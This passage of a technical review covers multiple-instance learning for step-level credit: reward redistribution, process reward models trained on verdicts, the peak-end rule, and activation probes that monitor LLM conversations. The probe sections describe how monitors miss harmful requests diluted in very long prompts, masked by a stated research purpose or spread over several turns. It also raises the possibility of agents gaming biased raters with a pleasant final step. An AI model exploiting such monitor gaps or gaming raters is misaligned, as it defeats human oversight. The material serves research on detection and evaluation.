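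The direct-input model produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they did better than agents trained with the true rewards and true hidden states, perhaps because the learned hidden state was easier to use. In Lunar Lander, only the direct-input model's agents reliably learned to hover. Its average error on step rewards was only about a fifth lower than the stepwise model's, so a small difference in average error can come with a large difference in what an agent learns. The Lunar Lander errors cover only the best five of ten training runs, because many of the others got stuck.

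The researchers simulated unreliable overseers by swapping returns between episodes. On all but one measure, the direct-input model became as inaccurate as the memoryless model with correct labels only when swaps affected at least 30 percent of its labels. They did not test the method on human judgments. People find it easier to compare two episodes, or to call one good or bad, than to give an exact return, but these simpler labels contain less information.

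*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* attaches rewards to sequences of actions within an episode, such as the actions that complete one driving task, so an episode can contain several labeled bags. Other later methods use attention weights, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a sequence. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) takes a model's score for a whole answer and divides it among the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in proportion to the attention each receives in the model's final prediction. A token with weight 0.3 in an answer that scores 2 gets 0.6. Attention weights are never negative, so no token in an answer with a negative score can get a positive share.

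*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a transformer to predict an episode's return. To find the reward for one step, it sets the attention weights for all other steps at the final position to zero and uses the resulting prediction. These rewards don't have to add up to the return, but the paper argues that current methods can't recover the true rewards from delayed ones anyway.

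### Prefixes as instances

A hidden state is a summary of the history. The prefixes that Jia and colleagues use as instances keep the whole history instead. Adding a step can't remove an earlier error, so as the episode continues, the label can switch on but never off:

y(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁) ≥ y(x₁, …, xₜ).

In the episode where the backup comes first, the prefixes are "backup" and "backup, deletion", and both are negative. In the other episode, they are "deletion" and "deletion, backup", and both are positive. The any-positive rule now gives the right verdict on both episodes because each instance includes the order of the steps.

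Labeling prefixes instead of separate steps also reduces the number of possible labelings. Ten separate steps can be labeled in 1,024 ways, but ten prefixes can be labeled in only eleven, one for each position of the first error and one for no error.

Jia and colleagues chose prefixes because the labels of single steps become ambiguous after the first error. In one solution they reproduce, a step multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The next step presents 3,104,400 as the final answer. That step follows from the one before it, but its conclusion is false, so one annotator might reasonably call it sound and another faulty. An agent's work can have the same problem. If an agent opens the wrong customer's account and then updates the address there without a typing error, it has carried out the second step correctly but made the damage worse.

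Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, avoid this ambiguity by using only the position of the first error. Let cₜ be the model's probability that step t is correct. Then

P(first error at step j) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cⱼ₋₁ × (1 − cⱼ),

and the probability of no error is the product of all the c's. For a solution with c's of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the first error is at step 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, and there is no error with probability 0.19. If an annotator puts the first error at step 3, ordinary training increases the 0.50 and doesn't use the fourth step at all.

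The product looks like the noisy-OR, but it doesn't require independent steps if each c is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. If all the doubt about the ten-step episode B comes from one possible misunderstanding at the first step, that step is correct with probability 0.60, and each later step is correct with probability 1 given that the earlier ones are. The product is 0.60, so the probability of at least one fault is 0.40, as it should be.

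Gadetsky and colleagues train their own model to find the first error in a solution without using annotators. They score each possible position of the first error by inserting a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step and using the probabilities a language model gives these marks. Scoring several solutions together made the results more reliable. The trained model's accuracy at finding first errors was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the same language model judging each solution separately. But joint scoring gave misleadingly high scores when every solution had its first error at the same position, which the researchers had to correct for.

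The last prefix is the whole episode, so its label always equals the verdict. When only the verdict is available, a model can therefore predict every verdict correctly without learning anything about the earlier prefixes. Jia and colleagues saw this when they trained a model with max pooling. In faulty solutions, its predictions stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply.

### Errors that the agent corrects

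Once a prefix is labeled 1 because it contains an error, every longer prefix is also labeled 1, which suits an overseer who doesn't forgive errors. But a language model may notice a mistake halfway through a solution, go back and reach the right answer. The label stays at 1 because the prefix still contains the error, even though an overseer who cares about the finished argument would approve it.

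Jia and colleagues suggest removing the statements a solution has withdrawn before judging what remains. The remaining argument would be represented as a graph, with a node for each premise or conclusion and an arrow from each statement to those derived from it. The graph contains an error if some node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it. Adding nodes can't remove an error, but withdrawing them can. After each step, a model would read the current graph written out as an ordinary solution and estimate the probability that it contains an error. A fall in that probability would indicate a repair, and a rise would indicate a new mistake. Jia and colleagues present this as a possible extension and report no experiments on it.

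Letting a later correction cancel an earlier error works better for reasoning than for actions. A false equation has no further consequences once it is corrected, but an agent can't take back an email that a customer has already read. Overseers may also disagree about actions that an agent can undo. If the agent restores a file it deleted, an overseer who judges the final state of the files would approve, while one who judges how carefully the agent worked might still reject.

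### Neighboring instances

Sometimes an instance is strong evidence only when similar instances are next to it. An overseer might ignore an occasional odd step but become suspicious of three in a row. In medical scans, a faint mark on one slice may be noise, while the same mark on several adjacent slices suggests disease. Methods that use such relationships are called correlated multiple-instance learning.

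*Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) tested how well these methods work on artificial data. Each bag contains 15 to 45 instances in a fixed order, and each instance has 768 features, only one of them informative. In a negative bag, every feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a positive bag, the informative feature has a mean of 2 in three adjacent instances.

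A single high value is weak evidence that a bag is positive. In a negative bag of thirty instances, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one informative value exceeds 2, but less than a 1 percent chance that any three neighboring values average more than 2.

Because the researchers designed the data, they could calculate the best possible prediction, called the Bayes estimator. Half the bags are positive, and with these settings the odds that a bag is positive simplify to

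odds = average over all starting positions u of exp(2(xᵤ + xᵤ₊₁ + xᵤ₊₂) − 6),

where x is the informative feature. The rule adds up each group of three neighbors, and the exponential gives the highest group much more influence than the others. If one group adds up to 6, its term is e⁶, or about 403. A group that adds up to 0 contributes only 0.002.

Harvey and colleagues measured each method by the probability that it ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one. They trained on up to 10,000 bags and compared each method with the Bayes estimator on 1,000 new bags. With the largest training set, models that pool instances by the maximum, the mean or ordinary attention scored at least 0.04 lower than the Bayes estimator. TransMIL, a transformer designed to use relationships between instances, scored at least 0.03 lower than the estimator at every training size.

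The best method, smooth attention pooling, first makes the description of each instance more like those of its neighbors. It chooses new descriptions gⱼ that minimize

α × ½ Σ Aⱼₖ ‖gⱼ − gₖ‖² + (1 − α) Σ ‖hⱼ − gⱼ‖².

Here hⱼ is the original description, Aⱼₖ is 1 if j and k are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and α sets the amount of smoothing. With 10,000 training bags, this method came within 0.014 of the Bayes estimator (95 percent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.022). The gap was about 0.1 when there were only 400 training bags and the mean of the special instances was 1 instead of 2.

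TransMIL nearly matched the Bayes estimator when Harvey and colleagues set its weights by hand, so its design was not the main obstacle. Ordinary training had failed to find such weights. They suggest that stronger safeguards against overfitting would help. Real data sets are often much smaller than theirs, and one that researchers use for this purpose has only 1,150 brain scans. Finding one useful feature among 768 is a hard test, but a learner with a few hundred verdicts and no information about which features matter faces a similar problem.

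### Links between distant steps

Related steps don't have to be adjacent. Reading a confidential file and posting a file publicly may be harmless in the same episode if the two files are unrelated. A presence rule can't distinguish this episode from one in which the agent posts the confidential material. A graph-based rule can, because it treats instances as nodes and makes the label depend on the links between them. It could reject only episodes in which information flowed from the confidential file to the public post. Similarly, ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms but differ in how those atoms are bonded.

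Data on an agent's work usually does not include the links between steps, so *AttnSR* (2026) estimates them from the agent's own attention. The link from one step to an earlier one is the average of the later message's attention to the earlier message and its attention to what the agent observed at that point. The method starts from the last step and passes relevance backward along these links, then uses the result to divide rewards among the steps. Strong attention shows that the agent used an earlier step, but the agent may have used it badly or relied on a step that was wrong. The sizes and signs of the rewards therefore also depend on how reliable the attention signal is and on how the outcome compares with a running baseline.

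### Peaks and endings

People's overall judgments can depend on the order of events even when the order makes no practical difference. *From Experience to Memory* describes a 1993 experiment in which participants watched short, plotless film clips, moved a slider to record how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, and then rated each clip as a whole. A weighted average of the most extreme moment and the final moments predicted these ratings best. According to *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, the overall ratings were similar whether or not participants had used the slider, and the delay before the rating made no difference.

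*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes another early experiment, in which participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

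This pattern is known as the peak-end rule, and the weak influence of length as duration neglect. If xₜ is how bad step t is, the rule is

score = w × max(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − w) × xₙ,

where w is between 0 and 1. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 at 14°C and falls steadily to 6 as the water warms, and let w be 0.5. The short trial scores 8 and the long one scores 7. The total pain, adding up the level at each second, is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one, so a sum makes the wrong prediction. But the mean is 8 for the short trial and 7.7 for the long one, so the collective rule also predicts that people prefer the longer trial.

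The two rules were also hard to tell apart in a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*. The correlation between the peak and end of an experience and its overall rating was 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. The average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well. Duration had almost no effect, and the first and least intense moments mattered less than the peak and end.

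The peak-end rule scores the ten-step episode A differently depending on where its suspect step occurs. With w = 0.5, A scores 0.95 if that step comes last and 0.50 if it comes anywhere earlier. Episode B scores 0.40 in any order. An overseer who rejected episodes scoring above 0.6 would therefore reject A only if the suspect step came last, even though the ten steps are the same.

Early and colleagues' hidden state can represent the peak-end rule, but it has to record the worst score so far and the latest score, before and after each step. The reward for each step is then the change that step makes to the peak-end score, and these changes add up to the final score. An agent trained on such rewards might learn to finish with an easy, pleasant step instead of working well throughout. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should satisfy a biased rating or the preferences behind it.

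It is uncertain how far the rule applies to people reviewing an agent's work. In most of the experiments, people recalled their own feelings, whereas a reviewer judges the quality of someone else's actions and can reread the record. The closest evidence, from *Mental effort and discomfort*, also relies on participants' ratings of their own experience, in this case of a demanding mental task. The peak, the end and the average each helped to predict the effort and discomfort they remembered, but the total did not.

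The effect also seems to depend on strong feelings and short delays. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews research in which the influence of the peak and end faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. In samples from three countries, people's ratings of an ordinary day followed the duration-weighted average of its moments and depended little on how the day ended. A reviewer usually gives a verdict soon after reading an episode, which favors the peak-end rule, but routine work rarely provokes strong feelings, which favors the mean. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* notes that length may also matter if something draws attention to it, and a reviewer will probably notice when a record is very long.

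Reviewers can also have good reasons to give the last step more weight, since it often contains the answer or the finished product. To separate these reasons from a bias toward whatever comes last, an experimenter could choose steps whose order doesn't affect the result, such as corrections to ten unrelated documents, and put the same poor correction in the middle for some reviewers and at the end for others. If reviewers rejected the work more often when the poor correction came last, its position would be the likely cause.

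## Pooling functions between the maximum and the mean

The peak-end rule combines the worst moment of an experience with its last one. Neural networks that learn from bags often use a compromise between the worst instance and the average of all instances. The network scores each instance, a pooling function combines the scores into a prediction, and training compares that prediction with the bag's label. The pooling function therefore serves as the aggregation rule. Pooling by the maximum applies the any-positive rule, and pooling by the mean applies the collective rule.

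### Which instances learn from a verdict

The pooling function also determines which instances learn from each verdict. Training changes the network in small steps along the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a score changed slightly. Let pᵢ be the score of instance i, P the prediction for the bag and L the loss. Then

∂L/∂pᵢ = ∂L/∂P × ∂P/∂pᵢ.

The first factor is the same for every instance in the bag and makes training raise P for a positive bag and lower it for a negative one. The second factor depends on the pooling function and gives the instance's share of the correction, called its credit.

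The maximum gives the highest-scoring instance a credit of 1 and the others 0, while the mean gives each of n instances a credit of 1/n. Both can cause problems when the labels follow the any-positive rule. All the instances in a negative bag are negative, but the maximum corrects only one of them at a time. In a positive bag, it raises the score of whichever instance already scores highest, even if that instance is negative. The mean raises the scores of all the instances in a positive bag, including the negative ones.

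Top-k pooling averages the k highest scores, so k = 1 gives the maximum and k = n gives the mean. Each of those k instances gets a credit of 1/k, and the rest get 0.

The softmax-weighted sum, which Jia and colleagues use in their process reward model, keeps every instance but gives higher scores more weight:

P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, where wᵢ = exp(pᵢ/α) / (exp(p₁/α) + … + exp(pₙ/α)).

The temperature α is a positive number that sets how uneven the weights are. The formula approaches the maximum as α falls toward zero and the mean as α grows. The credit of instance i is

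∂P/∂pᵢ = wᵢ + (wᵢ/α)(pᵢ − P).

The first term is the direct effect of a higher score. The second arises because a higher score also gives that instance more weight. If pᵢ is more than α below P, their sum is negative, so training on a positive bag lowers that score further. Training can then reinforce an early guess about which instance is responsible. Jia and colleagues avoid this by treating the weights as constants when they calculate the gradient, which then equals wᵢ.

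Attention pooling learns the weights separately. One part of the network gives each instance a score sᵢ and another gives it an attention score mᵢ:

P = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, where aᵢ = exp(mᵢ) / (exp(m₁) + … + exp(mₙ)).

The derivative of the bag prediction P with respect to an instance's score sᵢ is its attention weight aᵢ, and the derivative with respect to its attention logit mᵢ is aᵢ(sᵢ − P). In a positive bag, training moves attention toward instances that score above P. An instance with almost no attention contributes almost nothing to training, whatever its score. Another common version uses the attention weights to average the instances' feature vectors and classifies the result, without scoring individual instances. Neither version requires attention to fall on positive instances, and some attention networks even learn from the absence of an instance.

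### One setting that reverses a ranking

The ten-step episodes from earlier sections show how much the temperature matters. Episode A has one step with a fault probability of 0.95 and nine at 0.05, and episode B has ten at 0.40. At a temperature of 1, the suspect step in A counts for exp(0.95) = 2.59 and each of the others for exp(0.05) = 1.05. The suspect step then has 21 percent of the weight, and the episode scores

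0.21 × 0.95 + 0.79 × 0.05 = 0.24.

At a temperature of 0.2, the same step has a weight of exp(4.75) = 115.6 before normalization, and each of the others has a weight of exp(0.25) = 1.28. That step therefore gets 91 percent of the total weight, and the episode scores 0.87. Episode B scores 0.40 at any temperature because all its steps score 0.40.

| Pooling function | Score of A | Score of B | Credit of A's suspect step | Credit of A's other steps |
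|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax-weighted, α = 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.01 each |
| Top 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 for two, 0 for seven |
| Softmax-weighted, α = 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 each |
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 each |

The credits in the softmax rows are calculated with the weights held constant. At a temperature of 0.2, the full gradient would give the suspect step a credit of 1.28 and each other step −0.03.

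Below a temperature of about 0.52, A ranks as the worse episode, as it would for an overseer who judges by the worst step, while above it B ranks as worse, as it would for one who judges by the average. Adjusting the temperature to improve accuracy therefore also changes the assumed rule.

Because each pᵢ is between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than exp(1/α) times another. That limit is 148 at a temperature of 0.2 but only 2.7 at a temperature of 1, where the pooled score is much closer to the mean. Even at 0.2, a long episode can dilute a bad step. If A had 49 steps at 0.05 instead of nine, its score would fall from 0.87 to 0.63.

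### How the maximum collapsed

As before, the bags are mathematical solutions labeled by their final answers, and the instances are prefixes. Jia and colleagues call their version of the any-positive rule "weakest-link assignment".

They contrast it with two other ways of dividing the verdict on a solution among its steps. One adds up or averages the step scores, which gives every step the same credit. The other scores each step by the chance of still reaching a correct answer from there, which takes a lot of compute because a language model has to complete the solution many times.

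The maximum failed as a pooling function in the first experiments, although it seems the obvious choice for this task. These experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Math-Shepherd, a collection of 445,000 solutions. The model's ability to find errors improved at first, then collapsed as the model came to flag only the last prefix of a faulty solution, as the previous section described.

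This can happen because once the last prefix has the highest score in the incorrect solutions, it receives all the credit there, and the earlier prefixes get no signal that they contain errors. Once the model also predicts every verdict correctly, it has no loss left to reduce, so more data would not help. Attention pooling has the same weakness, since the network can put all its attention on the last prefix.

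The softmax-weighted sum penalizes a model for giving a high score only to the last prefix of an incorrect solution. Suppose the solution has ten prefixes and the model gives the last one a score of 1 and the others 0. The maximum is 1, which matches the label. The softmax-weighted sum is only 0.23 at a temperature of 1, so training continues to raise the earlier scores. At a temperature of 0.2 the sum is 0.94, so the penalty is much smaller.

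A high temperature also has a drawback. Suppose the error is in the sixth of ten steps, and the model correctly scores the first five prefixes 0 and the last five 1. The pooled score is 0.99 at a temperature of 0.2 but 0.73 at a temperature of 1. At the higher temperature, training could still reduce the loss on this solution by wrongly raising the scores of the first five prefixes. Only correct solutions with similar beginnings push those scores back down.

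### A guarantee and its condition

Jia and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature removes the conflict. If the any-positive rule holds, the expected loss has a unique minimum at the true instance labels, except on instances that have zero probability of appearing in a bag. A sequence of models whose expected loss approaches this minimum also approaches the true labels. The proof allows any dependence between the instances in a bag, so it covers overlapping prefixes.

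It does need a condition on the data. There must be a constant M such that, for every set S of negative instances,

P(bag is positive and contains an instance from S) ≤ M × P(bag is negative and contains an instance from S).

For mathematical solutions, this means that each sound prefix must also occur in at least one correct solution. If every solution that begins with a certain sound opening line goes wrong later, no verdict contradicts treating that line as the error. The larger M is, the rarer the contradicting evidence can be, and the lower the temperature has to be.

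The proof gives explicit limits. Let N be the largest bag size and let u be the solution of u × exp(u) = (N − 1)/e. The result holds if

α < 1 / (2(u + 1)) and −log(α(2u + 1)) + M log(1 − αu) > 0.

For bags of up to ten instances, u is about 1.10. A temperature below about 0.23 is then sufficient if M is 1, and one below about 0.10 is sufficient if M is 10, but higher temperatures may also work.

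The first condition always requires a temperature below 0.5, but the main experiments used a temperature of 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also describes the best possible model for the whole data distribution, without showing that training will find it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and call their choice of temperature a compromise between theory and practice.

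### Finding the first error

The trained models were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy at locating the first error in faulty solutions and its accuracy at recognizing solutions without errors. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a model can't score well by approving every solution.

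The softmax-weighted model had the highest average among the methods compared. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 40.2, and the next best method, PQM, averaged 38.1. PQM trains a model to rank steps by their value and needs an estimate of where the first error is. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the softmax-weighted model averaged 37.6, and ImplicitPRM, which gives every step equal credit, averaged 30.9.

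| Problems | Softmax-weighted, 7B | PQM, 7B | Softmax-weighted, 3B | ImplicitPRM, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 55.7 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| MATH | 48.7 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 34.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 26.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 | 22.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.9 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 12.4 |
| Average | 40.2 | 38.1 | 37.6 | 30.9 |

The larger model's lead came from the two easier sets, GSM8K and MATH. On Omni-MATH, it recognized 85 percent of the sound solutions but located the first error in only 11 percent of the faulty ones.

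Training uses no step labels, but choosing the temperature required them. Jia and colleagues tried twenty values from 0.1 to 2.0 with the larger model and kept 1, which worked best on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They point out that a held-out set with only final-answer labels couldn't have been used to choose it. PQM and ImplicitPRM also had a setting chosen on the MATH problems. Without those problems, the softmax-weighted model's lead shrinks to 1.0 point for the larger model and 6.2 for the smaller one.

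No temperature was best for every set. Raising it lowered scores on GSM8K, where errors are less common, and improved them on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, where errors are frequent. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the more even credit at higher temperatures, which encourages the model to find as many faulty prefixes as possible, at the risk of marking sound ones as faulty.

The best temperature also changed with the model and the training data. Another experiment used Qwen3-4B and 30,000 solutions, with verdicts derived from human step labels so that the any-positive rule held exactly. The best temperature was 0.2, with an average score of 64.3, which was better than mean pooling, attention pooling and two other pooling methods, and close to the score of a model trained on the step labels. Using the full gradient instead of constant weights reduced the score to 62.5. On a collection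 of reasoning from 14 subjects, including law and physics, the best temperature was 0.03, and the model scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for one trained on step labels.

The method tolerated some wrong verdicts. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the correct solutions in the 30,000 with faulty ones still labeled correct, the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The replacements imitate the errors of a checker that approves flawed reasoning because the final answer happens to be right.

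One of their examples is the solution from the previous section that multiplies 6 by 518,400 incorrectly in its third step. The model, trained only on verdicts, gave the solution's four prefixes fault probabilities of 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99, which places the error in the third step.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Pooling also matters for monitoring conversations with a language model. The model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. It adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The conversation is the bag, its tokens are the instances, and the label applies to the whole conversation.

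In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 synthetic examples, and tested them on six other datasets. They compared six pooling functions: the mean, the maximum, the last token, a softmax-weighted sum, attention, and the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens.

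Attention, softmax and the mean worked best, and differed only slightly. The softmax version used a temperature of 5 on scores with no upper limit, so a token needed a score 5 points higher than another to get 2.7 times its weight. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these three methods did best because the stakes of a conversation often depend on context from all of its tokens. Their verdicts therefore depend more on many tokens together than on a single bad one. The maximum and the 40-token average did almost as well on one collection of medical dialogues, perhaps because specific words determined the stakes there.

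A probe on the last token alone did poorly, even though each token's activations in a language model can reflect everything before it, much like a prefix. Jia and colleagues' model instead relied too much on the last prefix. The results probably differ because they trained the whole language model, which could learn to collect the information needed for its prediction at the end, whereas a probe has to use the activations as they are.

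One of McKenzie and colleagues' examples shows how attention can reduce the effect of a suspicious word. In a question about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had the highest stakes score, but the probe gave more attention to "research" and "purposes" and classified the conversation as low-stakes. This weighting is useful if the stated purpose is true, but a dishonest user could exploit it by stating a false one.

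None of the texts had more than 4,000 tokens, so the experiments provide little evidence about very long inputs. One warning sign was that a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, followed by a request for instructions on harassing people in the street, could score lower than a harmful request by itself.

### One bad passage in a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found severe dilution of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes use activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. The long test prompts consisted mainly of computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the harmful ones by placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before its last part.

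Besides the mean and attention, they tried a method called MultiMax. It scores every token in several ways, takes the maximum for each way separately, and adds up the maximums. Another method calculates an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

P = max over t of (aₜ₋₉sₜ₋₉ + … + aₜsₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ).

| Pooling function | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
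|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about a nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the mean. Even with attention, if each of the 100 tokens has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they have less than 2 percent of the total weight. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax to reduce attention's false alarms on long prompts, but in these results the problem with attention was missed attacks.

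Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts, because each extra token is another chance for one. Suppose a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of an alarming score, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the probe, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance. Averaging scores over ten-token windows before taking the maximum reduces this risk, because a single high-scoring token has to raise the average of its whole window.

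Kramár and colleagues selected the window method for further work. It can flag an input based on one bad passage, which suits these tests because the researchers made each long attack by inserting a single harmful request. The method missed 26 percent of attacks in which the conversation became malicious over several turns, compared with 9 percent of short, direct attacks.

Training attention on long prompts worked about as well as changing the pooling function, but required 22 times the resources of training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues also found that ordinary attention did very well on public data sets in which the training and test texts were similar. McKenzie and colleagues' preference for attention is therefore compatible with the Gemini results. Attention can learn suitable weights for the lengths in its training data, but those weights may fail on an input hundreds of times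 longer.

An automated search supported the move toward maximums. The researchers set out to improve a simple attention probe with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two the researchers chose for comparison both resembled MultiMax. The better one performed about as well overall as the window method.

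### Several signs or one longer passage

A single alarming passage can also be innocent. Biologists discuss dangerous viruses at work, and novelists invent new ones. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that pooling methods based on the maximum or softmax rely too heavily on a few such terms. Their probe looks for harmful requests about biological and chemical weapons. It averages the token scores zₜ over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows:

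z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16,

score = average of the eight largest z̄ₜ.

A second term in the loss penalizes uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless conversations. He and colleagues leave harmful conversations out of this term because the evidence in them may come in separate bursts. Including harmful conversations reduced accuracy in most of their tests.

The new probe, which combines top-8 pooling with an extra loss term, was compared with mean, softmax and attention pooling, Kramár and colleagues' window method, and SWiM, an earlier probe that weights 16-token windows by softmax. The main measure covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, and a perfect probe scores 100. In the biological tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the new probe scored 82, SWiM 65 and Kramár and colleagues' method 57. Top-8 pooling without the extra loss term scored 79, so most of the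 improvement over SWiM came from the pooling.

The weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, far fewer than the long Gemini prompts. On McKenzie and colleagues' texts, which averaged about 300 tokens, He and colleagues found that the new probe beat SWiM by about one point or less, and the best of the simpler methods did slightly better than the new probe. This agrees with McKenzie and colleagues' finding that simple averages work well on short, varied texts.

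Averaging eight windows worked better than averaging four, because a few isolated spikes had less influence. Sixteen worked worse than eight, because averaging too many windows brings in irrelevant text, a milder form of the problem with taking the mean of all windows.

He and colleagues interpret the method as requiring several signs that agree. The formula is less strict, because neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Eight consecutive windows cover only 23 tokens, so one passage slightly longer than a window can supply all eight. A single high-scoring token raises 16 windows by the same amount. If the other tokens all have equal scores, the average of the top eight windows equals the maximum. To require separate signs, a rule would need to select windows that don't overlap. Some of the improvement may instead come from training, where top-8 pooling spreads the gradient over more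 tokens.

The probe still flags persistent technical discussion as persistent bad intent. It wrongly flagged players asking for advice on a video game about spreading a disease, and it performed worse on long professional conversations full of specialist terms. Many passages in such conversations look suspicious, so requiring eight suspicious windows does little to prevent false positives.

### Different pooling for training and use

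A model can use one pooling function in training and another afterward. He and colleagues train with top-8 pooling, but score conversations in progress with a running average of the window scores that gives recent windows the most weight. Jia and colleagues train with the softmax-weighted sum, but multiply the step scores when using the model to choose the best of several solutions. This found a correct answer 55.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for the next best method, averaged over three solution generators and samples of 8, 32 and 64 solutions. Some of the other methods take the minimum instead, as Cheng and colleagues also do for rewards in reinforcement learning.

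Using different pooling functions in training and afterwards lets a designer spread credit widely in training and still apply a strict rule later. But scores that work well under one pooling function may work poorly under another. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention and then switched to MultiMax, it caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 44 percent of the long harmless prompts. Under attention, a high-scoring harmless token barely affects the output if its weight is small, so training does little to lower its score. The maximum ignores the attention weights, so the same token can trigger an alarm.

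## What a verdict reveals about single steps

Jia and colleagues' guarantee covers the any-positive rule. Under some other rules, a learner cannot determine the step labels from any number of verdicts, even if it is given the exact rule and predicts every verdict correctly.

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) identifies which rules allow a learner to recover the hidden labels. In its setting, each bag has M instances drawn independently from the same distribution, and a known rule turns their labels into the bag label. The model labels each instance separately. Its step error s is the share of instances it labels wrongly, and its verdict error v is the share of bags for which the rule, applied to the model's labels, gives the wrong bag label. The goal is a small s, but the learner can measure only v.

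### Bags with only one kind of label

The M-unambiguity condition applies to bags in which all M instances have the same label. It requires the verdict to differ for each label. If the labels are "sound" and "faulty", an episode of M sound steps must get a different verdict from an episode of M faulty steps.

The condition is necessary because the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of instances, including very uninformative ones. Suppose every episode consists of the same sound step repeated ten times. If ten faulty steps would get the same verdict as ten sound ones, a model that calls this step faulty still predicts every verdict correctly. Its verdict error is 0 but its step error is 1, and more data of this kind would never correct it.

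To see why the condition is also sufficient, let a be the probability that a random step is sound but the model calls it faulty, and b the probability of the opposite mistake, so that s = a + b. With probability a^M, an episode consists entirely of sound steps that the model calls faulty. The model then has M faulty steps where there are really M sound ones, and M-unambiguity makes its verdict wrong. The same argument applies to b, so

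v ≥ a^M + b^M ≥ 2 × (s/2)^M, and therefore s ≤ 2 × (v/2)^(1/M).

As the verdict error falls to zero, the step error must fall to zero too. Having more than two labels changes only the constants.

### Which rules pass

Wang and colleagues illustrate the condition mainly with sums and products of digits, but it is also easy to apply to yes/no step labels. The any-positive rule passes because an overseer who follows it approves an episode of ten sound steps and rejects an episode of ten faulty ones. Any rule that rejects episodes with at least r faulty steps, for r from 1 to M, also passes, including the majority rule. A count rule fails if its lower limit is at least 1 and its upper limit is below M, because the overseer then approves both an episode with no faulty steps and an episode with M faulty steps.

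Suppose an examiner approves a ten-question exam if three to seven of the questions are hard. A model that labels every hard question easy and every easy question hard finds 10 − k hard questions in an exam that has k. Because 10 − k is between three and seven exactly when k is, the model predicts every verdict correctly while mislabeling every question, whatever exams the training data contain.

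### When ordinary data are enough

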